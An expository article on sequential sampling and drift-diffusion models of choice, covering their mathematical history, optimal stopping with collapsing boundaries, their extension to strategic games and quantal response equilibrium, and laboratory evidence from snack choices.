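# Sequential Sampling Models of Choice and Their Extension to Games

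## What sequential sampling models are, and what a game adds

Sequential sampling models describe mathematically how a person reaches a decision. In these models, the decision maker takes in noisy pieces of evidence one after another, keeps a running total, and acts once the total is large enough. Because this process takes time, the models predict both which option a person will pick and the response time, meaning the time from the presentation of the choice to the answer. Psychologists first used them for quick judgements about sights and sounds, and economists and neuroscientists have since applied them to choices among snacks, gambles and savings plans.

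A person can make all of those choices alone. Game theory, the branch of mathematics and economics that studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose, developed separately, and for most of its history it did not account for how long people take to think. Researchers have only recently begun to ask whether people guessing what someone else will do also gather evidence up to a threshold, and if so, what that evidence is about.

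### From weapons testing to reaction times

The mathematics dates from the Second World War. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* reproduces Friedman's own account of how it started. The US Navy was comparing two projectile designs by firing them in pairs and recording which one won. Standard statistical practice was to fix the number of firings in advance, for instance at 1,000, and call a design superior if it won more than 53% of them. A naval captain objected that this could be wasteful, since an experienced officer would sometimes see after a few hundred rounds that there was no point in continuing. Friedman and his colleague W. Allen Wallis could not turn the objection into a procedure, so they took it to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose solution grew into the book *Sequential Analysis* (1947).

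Under Wald's rule, the experimenter has three options after every observation: accept the hypothesis, reject it, or take one more observation. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes an experiment that Becker ran in 1958, in which people turned over cards bearing letters and had to work out which of two mixtures the cards came from, say one with two Ps for every Q or one with equal numbers. A P is 4/3 times as likely under the first mixture as under the second (2/3 against 1/2), and a Q is 2/3 times as likely (1/3 against 1/2). Someone who starts from even odds can multiply the odds on the first mixture by 4/3 at each P and by 2/3 at each Q, or equivalently add logarithms, 0.29 for a P and −0.41 for a Q. The person stops when the odds reach some chosen level, such as nine to one either way. Eight Ps in a row would be enough, or six Qs, but a mixed run can go on for much longer.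 Becker's subjects behaved as Wald's theory predicts, to a first approximation.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that among all tests between two simple hypotheses with the same error rates, this one needs the fewest observations on average. (That is also why constant thresholds can be the best policy for a person who faces only two possible states of the world.)

Stone (1960), in *Models for Choice-Reaction Time*, proposed that people identify a signal by running something like Wald's test. Stone split the response time into an input time, in which information travels to whatever part of the mind makes the decision, a decision time, and a motor time for making the response. The test governs only the decision time. Stone did not compare the model with data, partly because so little existed, but did derive the prediction that a given answer should take equally long whether it is right or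 wrong, which caused trouble later.

Stone's running total moves in steps, which makes it a random walk, but in the diffusion model information accumulates continuously (Ratcliff and Rouder, 1998, *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions*).

### The simple drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model (DDM) is the standard sequential sampling model for choices between two options. In the notation of Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, the net evidence at time t is

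Z(t) = δt + α√2 · B(t).

B(t) is standard Brownian motion, a continuous random process whose change over any time s is normally distributed with mean zero and variance s. The drift δ is the average rate at which evidence moves towards one option. The other term adds noise with variance 2α² per unit of time. With δ = 1 and α = 1, evidence rises by an average of 1 per unit of time, with a standard deviation of 1.41, so it ends lower than it began in about one unit of time out of four.

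The person stops when Z reaches a boundary, at +b for one answer and at −b for the other. In the simple DDM these boundaries stay constant over time. The starting point is the level of the total before any evidence has come in: zero for an unbiased person, closer to one boundary for someone who leans towards that answer from the outset. Everything that Stone called input and motor time goes into a single quantity, the non-decision time. Myers, Interian and Moustafa (2022), in *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making*, put it typically at 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, depending partly on the movement, since people can usually move their eyes faster than they can press a key. (They set the boundaries at 0 and a, a common convention in psychology, so their a corresponds to 2b.)

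Much of the model's appeal is that it separates these parts. Myers and colleagues give the example of two groups of patients who both respond more slowly than healthy people. One group may be more cautious (a larger b), while illness may have slowed the other group's movements (a longer non-decision time). Average response times alone would not distinguish the two groups.

How often is an unbiased person right? Suppose δ is positive, so that +b is the correct boundary, and suppose the process stops at time t. At that moment Z equals either b or −b. Evidence at time t has a normal distribution with mean δt and variance 2α²t, and the ratio of its density at b to its density at −b works out at exp(δb/α²), with t cancelling. Fudenberg and colleagues show by a symmetry argument that it makes no difference to this ratio that Z must have stayed between the boundaries until then. The ratio is the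 odds of a correct answer, so

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−δb/α²)).

The mean decision time follows by bookkeeping. Evidence drifts at δ per unit of time, so the average total at the moment of stopping must equal δ times the average stopping time. That average total is b · P(correct) − b · (1 − P(correct)), which simplifies to b · tanh(δb/(2α²)), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Dividing by δ gives

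mean decision time = (b/δ) · tanh(δb/(2α²)).

*Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016) gives both results for any starting point. With α = 1, the formulas yield the following.

| Drift δ | Boundary b | Correct answers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 1.52 |
| 1 | 4 | 98% | 3.86 |
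| 0.2 | 2 | 60% | 1.97 |

The rows with δ = 1 show the speed-accuracy trade-off, which researchers have found in animals from house-hunting ants to monkeys, according to Heitz. Moving the boundary from 1 to 2 raises accuracy by 15 percentage points but more than triples the decision time. Moving it from 2 to 4 adds ten more points and takes another 2.3 units of time. We can also quantify the naval captain's complaint. At δ = 1, someone who fixed the viewing time in advance and chose by the sign of the total would need 2.78 units of time to be right 88% of the time. Stopping at a boundary gives the same accuracy in 1.52 units on average, because the decision comes early when the evidence is clear.

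Close choices are slow as well as inaccurate. With the boundary b at 2, cutting the drift δ from 1 to 0.2 lowers accuracy to 60% and lengthens the average decision from 1.52 to 1.97. As δ approaches zero, the mean time approaches b²/(2α²), which is 2 in this case, and accuracy approaches 50%. A person with fixed boundaries therefore spends longest on the decisions with the least at stake. Economists often infer from a person's slow choice that the choice was close for that person. Gonçalves (2022) calls this inference time-revealed indifference in *Sequential Sampling Equilibrium*.

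The inference is useful, but it assumes that the boundaries stay fixed. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (2024) considers a person who stops optimally given the problem's difficulty, measured by the ratio of drift to noise. Expected decision time then rises with difficulty up to a point and falls beyond it, because a problem that is too hard is not worth the effort. Coricelli, Polonio and Vostroknutov, in *The process of choice in games*, relay a different objection from psychologists, that people slow down when a stereotype conflicts with the statistics, even if the options are no harder to tell apart.

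A biased starting point affects both speed and accuracy. With δ = 1 and b = 2, a person who starts halfway towards the correct boundary chooses correctly 97% of the time and takes 0.87 units of time on average. If the same person starts halfway towards the wrong boundary, accuracy falls to 64% and the average time rises to 1.58 units.

### Slow errors, and choices between goods

Because t cancels in the odds, accuracy in the simple DDM is the same for fast and slow answers. Stone made the same prediction, and it often fails. Fudenberg and colleagues cite many experiments in which slower decisions are less likely to be correct, a pattern they call decreasing accuracy.

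In 1978 the psychologist Roger Ratcliff remedied this problem and made the model practical by letting the drift vary from trial to trial. Suppose half of a person's trials have δ = 1 and the other half δ = 0.2, all with b = 2. Within each half, right and wrong answers take equally long. But most of the errors come from the low-drift trials, which are also slower, so across all trials errors take 1.87 units on average and correct answers 1.71. A collapsing boundary, one that shrinks as time passes, also produces decreasing accuracy, even when the drift never changes. The two explanations can be hard to separate from average times, and they imply different accounts of what the person is doing.

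In experiments like Ratcliff's, the evidence came from a stimulus or a memory test with a right answer, whereas nothing on the screen makes one of two snacks the right choice. Researchers who apply the DDM to such choices use the drift to represent the difference in value between the two items. They usually have people rate every item beforehand and count a choice as "correct" if the person picks the higher-rated item. It is less clear what the person samples while deciding. Gonçalves describes the usual interpretation, that people draw on memory even in new situations, and cites neurological work in its support. This interpretation is plausible for snacks, since people can remember eating them.

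*The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* (Spiliopoulos and Ortmann, 2017) sorts research on response times into three waves. The first covered perception and memory, the second covered individual choices such as lotteries, and the most recent covers games.

### The game theory needed

A game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Suppose Ann wants to run into Ben, Ben wants to avoid Ann, and each must choose the café or the park without knowing the other's choice. The payoff table gives Ann's payoff first and Ben's second.

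| | Ben: café | Ben: park |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: café | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Ann: park | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the player expects the other to do. If Ann expects Ben at the café, her best response is the café. If Ben expects Ann at the café, his best response is the park.

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. Ann might toss a coin to decide, or go to the café two days out of three. If Ben goes to the café with probability q, the café is worth 4q to Ann on average and the park is worth 1 − q.

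In a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so nobody gains by changing alone. No pair of definite actions is an equilibrium here, because one player would always gain by switching. The only equilibrium is mixed. Ann goes to the café with probability 2/3, which makes Ben indifferent between his actions, and Ben goes there with probability 1/5, which makes Ann indifferent between hers. Oddly, Ann's probabilities do not depend on her own payoffs. If meeting at the café were worth 1 to her instead of 4, she would still go there with probability 2/3, and only Ben's behaviour would change.

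Rationalizability is a weaker requirement. It removes any action that is never a best response, then any action that is never a best response to what remains, and so on. An action that survives k rounds is k-rationalizable. In the original game, every action survives. But suppose Ann would lose 1 by going to the park, wherever Ben was. The park is then never a best response for her, so the first round removes it. Going to the café is a best response for Ben only if Ann might be in the park, so the second round removes that too, leaving Ann at the café and Ben in the park. Economists call a game dominance-solvable if this process leaves only one action for each player.

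Level-k reasoning is a theory about how far people follow such a chain. A level-0 player chooses by some naive rule, often at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In the altered game, a level-1 Ben thinks Ann is equally likely to be in either place, so he goes to the café, where his expected payoff is 1, compared with 0.5 at the park. A level-2 Ben realises that Ann will avoid the park, so he goes there.

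Quantal response equilibrium keeps the mutual consistency of Nash equilibrium but lets people make mistakes, with mistakes rarer the more payoff they lose. In its usual logit form, a player with two actions picks a given one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λD)), where D is that action's advantage in expected payoff, given how the other player really behaves, and λ is the player's sensitivity to payoffs. With λ = 1 in the original game, Ann goes to the café 76% of the time and Ben 43%. Lowering Ann's prize at the café from 4 to 1 reduces her probability of going there to about 55%. Experiments have repeatedly found this own-payoff effect, in which raising a player's payoff to an action makes that player choose it more often, so in this respect quantal response equilibrium is closer to real behaviour than Nash equilibrium is.

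### What the evidence is about

If we model Ann's choice as a DDM, her drift should reflect how much better the café is for her than the park, which is 4q − (1 − q), or 5q − 1. When she chooses between snacks, the drift depends on the snacks and her tastes. Here it also depends on Ben's behavior, which q describes, and it changes sign as q passes one fifth.

We can still assume that each player's evidence is correct on average, so that Ann's drift equals 5q − 1 for the true q and Ben's equals the corresponding difference for him. The DDM formula for P(correct) then has the logit form, with λ = b/α². Requiring the two players' choice probabilities to be consistent with each other gives the quantal response equilibrium again, but the model now also predicts decision times. For b = 1 and α = 1, Ann takes 0.45 units of time on average and Ben, whose two options are closer in value, takes 0.50.

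This construction assumes away the hard part. Ben has not chosen yet, so Ann has no stimulus to observe whose average reveals q. The construction also conflicts with Nash equilibrium at any finite boundary. If Ben went to the café one time in five, Ann's drift would be zero. She would then deliberate for the longest average time her boundary allows and go to the café half the time, whereas the equilibrium requires two thirds.

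A sequential sampling model of a game therefore has to specify what the evidence is about and where it comes from. Ann faces strategic uncertainty, or uncertainty about what the other player will do. She might try to reduce it by remembering how people like Ben have behaved in similar situations, or by working through his payoffs, which requires her to consider what he thinks she will do. In some settings she can watch which way he starts to walk. There is no reason to expect these processes to take the same time or to go wrong in the same way.

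Gonçalves favours the view that players sample from memory. Players can learn a stable pattern of behaviour, such as how likely a restaurant is to be too crowded, and sample from it before they act, although they cannot learn an action that someone has yet to take. Gonçalves uses this idea to define a solution concept, sequential sampling equilibrium, in which sampling has a cost and each player decides when to stop.

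Sampling of this kind adds a type of error that the logit formula lacks. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) distinguishes noise in the choice itself from error that arises because a player has seen only a few of the opponents' actions. Suppose Ben goes to the café one time in ten. The park is then better for Ann, with an expected payoff of 0.9 against 0.4 for the café. If she recalls three past occasions and treats them as representative, there is a 27% chance that Ben was at the café on at least one of them, which is enough to make the café look better. She then goes to the wrong place even if there is no noise in her choice.

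None of the concepts in the previous paragraphs on Ann and Ben predicts how long a decision takes without an added assumption about time. Nash equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium yield probabilities, and rationalizability yields a set of actions. Level-k reasoning has steps, but the idea that more steps take more time is an extra assumption about people that the theory doesn't need. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann point out that many leading behavioural models, including prospect theory and the standard models of fairness, also don't predict decision times. They recommend models that specify the process of deciding along with its result, partly because such models are easier to refute, since they can fail on either the choices or the times.

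Such models already have findings to explain. Gonçalves notes that in dominance-solvable games, faster decisions tend to go with less sophisticated actions, while higher stakes bring longer decisions and more sophisticated play. In games with two actions, slow choices tend to come from players who are close to indifferent. These patterns resemble those seen when people choose alone, though Coricelli and colleagues find that few researchers have tried to apply the DDM to strategic situations. A long pause in a game can also have more than one explanation. Ann may be slow because she has a good idea of Ben's habits and they make the café and the park about equally attractive, or because she has very little idea what he will do.

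## Optimal stopping for one person: known versus unknown differences in value

Even someone choosing alone may not know how much better one option is than the other. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if she knows the size of the difference and only has to learn which option is better, the best boundary is constant, as in the simple DDM. If she also has to learn the size, she should eventually settle for weaker and weaker evidence, and her slow choices will tend to be worse than her quick ones.

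### The stopping problem

Suppose a diner is choosing between a soup and a curry. Her utility from the soup is θ₁ and her utility from the curry is θ₂, and she is unsure of both. While she thinks, she receives a noisy signal about each dish:

dZᵢ = θᵢ dt + α dBᵢ, for i = 1, 2.

In a short time dt, the signal about the soup rises by θ₁dt on average, with noise of variance α²dt. The noise in one signal is independent of the noise in the other. Thinking costs her c per unit of time. When she stops, at time τ, she orders the dish with the higher expected utility given everything she has learned. If X₁ and X₂ are those expected utilities, her problem is to find the stopping rule that maximises

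E[max(X₁(τ), X₂(τ)) − cτ].

She only needs to know which dish is better, so she can subtract one signal from the other. The difference, Z = Z₁ − Z₂, has drift δ = θ₁ − θ₂ and variance 2α² per unit of time, which makes it the evidence process of the DDM. Her beliefs before she starts thinking then determine the boundary.

Statisticians had been working on another form of this problem since Herman Chernoff posed it in 1961. Breakwell and Chernoff (1964), in *Sequential Tests for the Mean of a Normal Distribution II (Large t)*, describe an observer who watches a Brownian motion and must say whether its drift is positive or negative. The observer incurs a constant penalty per unit of time spent watching, and a wrong answer adds a penalty proportional to the size of the drift, so a mistake about a tiny drift hardly matters. The diner, likewise, wants to minimise the penalty for her time plus her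 regret, which is how much more she would have enjoyed the other dish if she chose wrongly.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same solution. The utility of the dish she orders equals the utility of the better dish minus her regret. The stopping rule doesn't affect the average utility of the better dish, so maximising her utility net of time costs is the same as minimising regret plus time costs. Breakwell and Chernoff approximated the best boundary for an observer who has watched for a long time, and Chernoff (1965), in *Sequential Test for the Mean of a Normal Distribution III (Small t)*, approximated it for one who has just begun. But Fudenberg and colleagues found nothing in this literature on whether late decisions are more or less accurate than early ones.

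### When the diner knows the size of the difference

Suppose the diner is certain that one dish is better than the other by an amount D, and at first thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. After she has seen evidence Z, her log odds in favour of the soup are DZ/α², regardless of how much time has passed. With D = 1 and α = 1, reaching Z = 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1 on the soup, whether it took her one unit of time or fifty. Her prospects from then on are also the same in both cases. If it is worth continuing at some level of evidence early on, it is therefore worth continuing at that level later, so the best boundary is constant.

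This is Wald's sequential test. In 1949, Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick solved the version with prior beliefs, and in 1969 Shiryaev treated it in continuous time.

The formulas for accuracy and mean decision time in the simple DDM also tell us where the boundary should be. With D = 1 and α = 1, a boundary at b gives the diner an expected gain over the worse dish of P(correct) − c × (mean decision time). This is largest when

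sinh(b) + b = 1/(2c),

where sinh(b) = (eᵇ − e⁻ᵇ)/2. If c = 0.05, the best b is 2.69. The diner then orders the better dish 94% of the time and takes 2.35 units of time on average. If thinking costs twice as much, the best b drops to 1.86, and she is right 87% of the time after an average of 1.36 units.

Suppose she has been thinking for 20 units and Z is back at zero. She knows that the dishes are not equally good, so she attributes the balanced evidence to noise. Her odds are even again, and she expects to need another 2.35 units. She would carry on however often this happened. That may be sensible for someone watching dots on a screen with a fixed proportion moving one way, but it is a strange way to choose between dishes.

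### When she has to learn the size as well

In the uncertain-difference model, the diner's prior for each utility is normal with variance σ₀², and her beliefs about the two dishes are independent. For simplicity, suppose also that she expects to like them equally. After t units of time, her uncertainty about each dish has variance

σₜ² = 1/(σ₀⁻² + α⁻²t),

and the amount by which she expects to prefer the soup is Zσₜ²/α². The variance falls on a fixed schedule, whatever the signals turn out to be. With σ₀ = α = 1, the expected difference is simply Z/(1 + t). A total of 2 after one unit of time therefore leads her to expect that the soup is better by 1, but the same total after nine units leads her to expect an advantage of only 0.2.

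Balanced evidence now suggests that the dishes are close in value. If Z is zero after 20 units, her best guess is that they are equally good, and the standard deviation of her belief about the difference has fallen from 1.41 at the start to 0.31. She probably has little to lose by ordering either, so she should stop.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that her best policy is to stop once the expected difference reaches a threshold k(t), which is always positive, falls strictly over time and tends to zero. It is positive because when the two options look equally good, thinking a moment longer is always worthwhile. Over a very short time s, the value of the information is of order √s, while the cost is only cs. The threshold falls because new signals move her beliefs less and less. It tends to zero because otherwise she would assign positive probability to thinking forever, at infinite cost.

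In terms of evidence, the boundary is b(t) = α²k(t)/σₜ², and it goes to zero at rate 1/t.

The boundary declines here both because the diner learns less from further thinking and because a long deliberation suggests that the choice doesn't matter much. Fudenberg and colleagues compare this with a problem that Bather studied in 1962, in which only the first reason applies, because the person knows how much is at stake but not how strong the signal is. The boundary still collapses, but at the slower rate 1/√t.

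Ekström and Vaicenavicius (2015), in *Bayesian sequential testing of the drift of a Brownian motion*, allow almost any prior about the drift, but assume that the penalty for a mistake is the same however small the difference. They prove that the confidence an observer should require never rises over time. How far it falls depends on whether the prior allows near ties. If differences arbitrarily close to zero are possible in both directions, the required confidence falls to 50%. If the observer is instead sure that the difference is at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, and values arbitrarily close to 0.5 are possible in both directions, it falls only to the level that is optimal for someone who knows the size of the difference is exactly 0.5. So an observer can be quite unsure of the size of the difference without the boundary collapsing to zero, as long as she can rule out a near tie.

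### An approximate boundary

The optimal b(t) in the uncertain-difference model has no explicit formula. For large t, Fudenberg and colleagues show that it is close to

b̄(t) = 1/(2c(σ₀⁻² + α⁻²t)).

A short calculation gives the same expression. Suppose the diner could keep learning at her current speed forever. Her expected difference would then change randomly, with a constant variance per unit of time, v = 2σₜ⁴/α². Starting from zero, it would take k²/v units of time on average to reach k or −k, at a cost of ck²/v. She would then gain k/2, because a dish that is ahead by k is worth k/2 more on average than one chosen at random. The net gain, k/2 − ck²/v, is largest at k = v/(4c), and converting this threshold from expected utility into evidence gives b̄(t).

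In reality her learning slows down, so this calculation overstates the value of further thinking, and the true boundary is lower. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) confirm numerically in *Online Appendix to Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* that their computed boundary lies below the approximation.

With σ₀ = α = 1 and c = 0.05, the formula for the boundary becomes 10/(1 + t). It is useless at t = 0, where the diner would keep thinking until she expected a difference of 10, about seven standard deviations of her prior. At t = 4, the boundary is 2. A diner whose expected difference is zero would then expect to think for another two units of time, during which her speed of learning would fall by about half, so the assumption of constant speed is still poor. At t = 9, she would expect to think for another half a unit, and her learning would slow by less than a tenth.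 The approximation is therefore somewhat too high at t = 4 but better by t = 9, and it keeps improving as t grows.

When costs are very high, the person's behaviour would also be hard to tell apart from the simple DDM, even at the start, because she decides before her learning has had time to slow down. Her boundary is therefore roughly constant over the short time she spends thinking.

### From the boundary to accuracy

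Suppose the soup really is better, so δ is positive. With a constant boundary, the odds that the diner orders it are exp(δb/α²), the ratio of the density of Z at b to its density at −b. If the boundary changes over time, b(t) replaces b.

But the diner stops at time t only if she has not already stopped, and this has to be taken into account. If we fix where a Brownian path starts and where it is at time t, the drift has no further influence on its shape in between. Now turn upside down a path that ends at b(t) without having touched either boundary on the way. The result is a path that ends at −b(t), and since the boundaries are symmetric, it has not touched them either. The chance of having lasted until t is therefore the same for both endpoints, and it cancels. Among choices made at time t, the odds of a correct one are

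exp(δb(t)/α²).

This gives Theorem 1 of Fudenberg and colleagues: for a fixed problem, accuracy rises with decision time if the boundary rises, falls if it falls, and stays constant if it is constant. With δ = 1 and the boundary 10/(1 + t), accuracy is 88% at t = 4, 73% at t = 9 and 62% at t = 19. (The first figure is somewhat too high, for the reason given above.)

Longer thinking can go with worse choices, even though the diner knows more at t = 9 than at t = 4, because she decides when to stop. She stops early when the signals happen to be strong, so the cases still unresolved at t = 9 are those in which they were not. With a constant boundary, this selection exactly offsets the benefit of having more information, and with a falling boundary it outweighs that benefit. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015), an earlier version of the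 paper, considers what happens if somebody else decides when she must stop. Accuracy then rises with time. If a waiter interrupted her at a time fixed in advance and she chose by the sign of Z, she would be right 92% of the time at t = 4 and 98% at t = 9.

When the same person faces the same problem many times, her accuracy doesn't have to fall steadily with decision time. The threshold k(t) always declines, but b(t) is k(t) multiplied by α²/σₜ², which grows as she learns. Fudenberg and colleagues give a case, with σ₀ = 1.8, α = 2 and c = 0.02, in which the optimal boundary first rises and then falls. If a diner with these parameters chose between the same soup and curry repeatedly, with no memory of earlier decisions, her moderately fast choices would be more accurate than her very fast ones. They take this as a warning against choosing a boundary shape because it looks intuitive.

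### Easy and hard problems together

Researchers seldom see one person make the same choice often enough to measure accuracy at each decision time, so they usually pool easy and hard choices. Pooling adds another selection effect, because quick decisions come disproportionately from the easy choices.

Suppose the diner sees a new pair of dishes every day, and the differences between them follow the same normal distribution as her prior. If she stops at time t with evidence b(t), the difference has a mean of b(t)σₜ²/α² and a standard deviation of √2σₜ, given what she has seen. The probability that she has chosen correctly is therefore

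Φ(b(t)σₜ/(√2α²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Since σₜ falls over time, so does accuracy, unless the boundary rises fast enough to compensate. In the example, it would have to rise at least as fast as √(1 + t). The table shows accuracy for a single problem with δ = 1 and for the whole mixture, with σ₀ = α = 1.

| Decision time | Constant boundary of 2, δ = 1 | Constant boundary of 2, mixture | Boundary 10/(1 + t), δ = 1 | Boundary 10/(1 + t), mixture |
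|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88% | 74% | 88% | 74% |
| 9 | 88% | 67% | 73% | 59% |
| 19 | 88% | 62% | 62% | 53% |

Slow choices in the mixture are worse even with a constant boundary, much as they are in Ratcliff's model, where the drift varies from trial to trial. Unlike the mixture, Ratcliff's model has no foundation in optimal learning. A person who knew that problems varied in difficulty would not want to keep her boundary constant.

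When a person stops optimally, her boundary may rise for a while, but Fudenberg and colleagues prove that it never rises fast enough for her accuracy in the mixture to increase with decision time (Proposition 3). The proof uses a change of units. At time t, the diner is in the same position as someone just starting out with a prior standard deviation of σₜ. If we measure utility in units of σₜ and rescale time to match, her problem becomes the original one (with σ₀ = 1), except that the cost of thinking is c/σₜ³. In the example, σₜ has halved by t = 3, so she behaves like a beginner whose cost of thinking is eight times as high. A higher cost lowers the threshold in these units, so the lead she requires shrinks relative to her remaining uncertainty, and that ratio determines how often she is right. The result also holds if she initially expects to like one dish more.

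The same reasoning supports time-revealed indifference, within limits. Before the diner starts, there is a 28% chance that the two dishes differ in value by less than 0.5. Under the approximate boundary, that chance rises to 72% if she stops at t = 9 and to 89% if she stops at t = 19. Someone who sees only her decision time can therefore reasonably infer from a slow choice that the dishes were close in value.

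The inference requires that the choices come from the same class of problems. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of a choice between two houses and a choice between two lunches, with the same difference in utility in each. People probably have wider priors about houses, so they should spend longer choosing between them, even though the choice is no closer.

A person with a higher cost of time has a lower boundary, so she stops earlier and is less accurate at any given decision time. Raising the cost from 0.05 to 0.1 lowers the approximate boundary at t = 4 from 2 to 1, and lowers accuracy with δ = 1 from 88% to 73%. So impatient people can easily be both faster and less accurate than patient people, even though each person's own fast choices are her most accurate. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest this may explain why people who respond more quickly on cognitive reflection tests, which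 are short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, are less likely to be correct.

Proposition 3 also assumes that the diner's prior is correct. Fudenberg and colleagues expect accuracy to fall, at least approximately, when the prior is approximately right, but have not proved it. The assumption of a correct prior is easier to accept for someone who has made hundreds of similar choices than for someone in an unfamiliar situation.

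### Costs that change over time

The results so far assume that each unit of thinking time costs the same. Suppose instead that thinking until time t costs d(t) in total, where d can be any function. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if a person can stop only at times on a finite list, any finite boundary is optimal for some d, whether or not the person knows the size of the difference (Theorem 6).

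The proof in the online appendix uses the fact that another look at the evidence is worth less when one option has a larger lead, since a larger lead is harder to overturn. For any cost of the next look, there is therefore a lead at which the person is indifferent between looking and stopping. Changing the cost changes that lead, so setting the cost of each look separately can produce any boundary.

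So a collapsing boundary does not by itself show that someone is unsure about the size of the difference. A diner who knows the difference but gets hungrier by the minute would also have one. Fudenberg and colleagues point out in their 2015 version that a diner with constant costs who has to order before the kitchen closes would have one too.

Rising boundaries are harder to justify. Ekström and Vaicenavicius note that the confidence their observer requires never rises, even if the cost of observation increases over time. For a person who knows the size of the difference, confidence rises and falls with the evidence, so she could want more evidence later only if the cost of thinking fell over time. That is possible, but a researcher who relies on it ought to have an independent reason to believe it.

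The assumption that evidence follows a Brownian motion is just as important. In the 2015 version, Fudenberg and colleagues show that if the evidence may follow an arbitrary random process, a model with boundaries can reproduce any pattern of choices and decision times. The uncertain-difference model makes testable predictions because it combines Brownian signals, normal priors and a constant cost, so any test of the model tests all three assumptions jointly.

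### Attention and larger menus

So far, the diner has learned about both dishes at the same speed. Fudenberg and colleagues also let her split a fixed amount of attention between the two signals and change the split at any moment without penalty. If she starts out equally unsure about both dishes, an equal split is optimal throughout, and the boundary is the same as before.

Equal attention is optimal because attention has diminishing returns. With σ₀ = α = 1, equal attention for four units of time reduces the variance of each utility from 1 to 0.2, so the variance of the difference is 0.4. If she spends the same total attention on the soup alone, its variance falls to 0.11 but the curry's stays at 1, so the variance of the difference is 1.11. Equal attention gives the lowest variance at every moment, and faster learning helps whatever stopping rule she uses.

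*Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) shows that if she is less sure about one dish, she should study that one first. Suppose her prior variance is 4 for the curry, which she has never tried, and 1 for the soup. With the same attention budget, she should think only about the curry for the first 0.375 units of time. By then she is equally unsure about both dishes, and she divides her attention evenly from that point on. The paper proves that accuracy is still at least as high for earlier decisions as for later ones. It also shows that where to look can be settled separately from when to stop, which is why the accuracy result still holds.

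In Michael Woodford's 2014 model, a person chooses how her evidence depends on the true utilities, within a limit on how much information she can take in, but must keep her boundaries constant over time. Fudenberg and colleagues describe their approach as complementary to this one, since theirs takes the evidence as given and optimises the stopping rule.

Most of this theory deals with two options. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) applies it to board games, where a player usually has many possible moves, by treating the moves in pairs. The player has some prior idea of how good each move is but is unsure which is best, because of the position's complexity or strategic uncertainty. The paper reports findings consistent with the uncertain-difference model. It argues that players decide early when they receive strong signals, and that this selection produces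 the observed pattern only if the values of the moves are uncertain. This claim is too strong, because by Theorem 6 a suitable cost of time could produce the same pattern in a player who knew exactly how much better the best move was.

### Recovering the boundary from data

A person's boundary cannot be observed directly, but her choices and decision times determine it if δ is known. By the odds formula, b(t)/α² equals the log odds of a correct choice at time t, divided by δ. With δ = 1, accuracy of 88%, 73% and 62% at times 4, 9 and 19 gives values of 2, 1 and 0.5. These values give the boundary's shape. The mean decision time then gives its scale, because the average evidence at stopping must equal δ times the average decision time. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that exactly one α and one boundary fit any set of probabilities that a DDM can generate. In the uncertain-difference model,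 these probabilities also determine unique values of c and σ₀.

In an experiment with moving dots, the researcher sets the difference and so knows δ, but in a choice between foods, δ depends on the chooser's preferences. When Fudenberg and colleagues fit the model to choices between snacks, they assume that δ equals the difference between the two items' ratings. They cannot instead estimate how many units of utility a rating point is worth, because the data do not determine a unique set of estimates once that parameter is added.

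## Laboratory tests on individual choices

The snack choices come from an experiment that Krajbich, Armel and Rangel published in 2010. They asked 39 people not to eat for three hours and then had them rate 70 foods from −10 to +10. Each person then made 100 choices between two foods. The experimenters left out foods with negative ratings, used no food in more than six trials, and paired only foods whose ratings differed by five points or less. At the end, they drew one trial at random, and the person had to stay in the room for half an hour and eat the food chosen in that trial.

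### What the snack choices show

Fudenberg and colleagues fitted the boundary b(t) = 1/(g + ht) separately to each person's choices and decision times. This boundary is constant if h is zero, but if h is positive it falls with the same shape as the approximate boundary of the uncertain-difference model. For 36 of the 39 people, h differed significantly from zero at the 3% level.

This shape also fitted better than an exponential decline, g · exp(−ht), for 30 of the 39. Both formulas have the same number of parameters, so neither had an advantage in flexibility. But when Fudenberg and colleagues replaced the approximation with the exact optimal boundary, they could not tell whether it fitted better than the exponential, because many parameter values fitted almost equally well and they had used different methods to fit the two boundaries.

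If a person's boundary falls, her slow choices between the same two foods should be less accurate than her quick ones. The fits therefore imply that accuracy decreases with choice time for nearly everyone. The raw times show this much less clearly. Only 12 people had a significant difference (at the 5% level) between their average times for correct and incorrect choices, and all 12 were faster when correct. Seven people were slower when correct, but none significantly.

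Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that there may have been too few errors to detect more differences between the times of errors and correct choices. If someone makes 20 errors in 100 trials, the standard error of the difference between the two average times is a quarter of the standard deviation of that person's times. The difference then has to reach about half a standard deviation to be significant, and the true difference could easily be smaller. In the earlier example, a person with a constant boundary of 2 faces drifts of 1 and 0.2 equally often. Errors take 1.87 units of time on average and correct choices 1.71, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations. With 100 trials, a researcher would find this difference significant about 8% of the time.

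The 27 people without a significant difference are therefore weak evidence against falling boundaries. Twelve of the 39 people were significantly slower when wrong, and chance alone would have produced about one such result, so the group as a whole does seem to have been slower when wrong.

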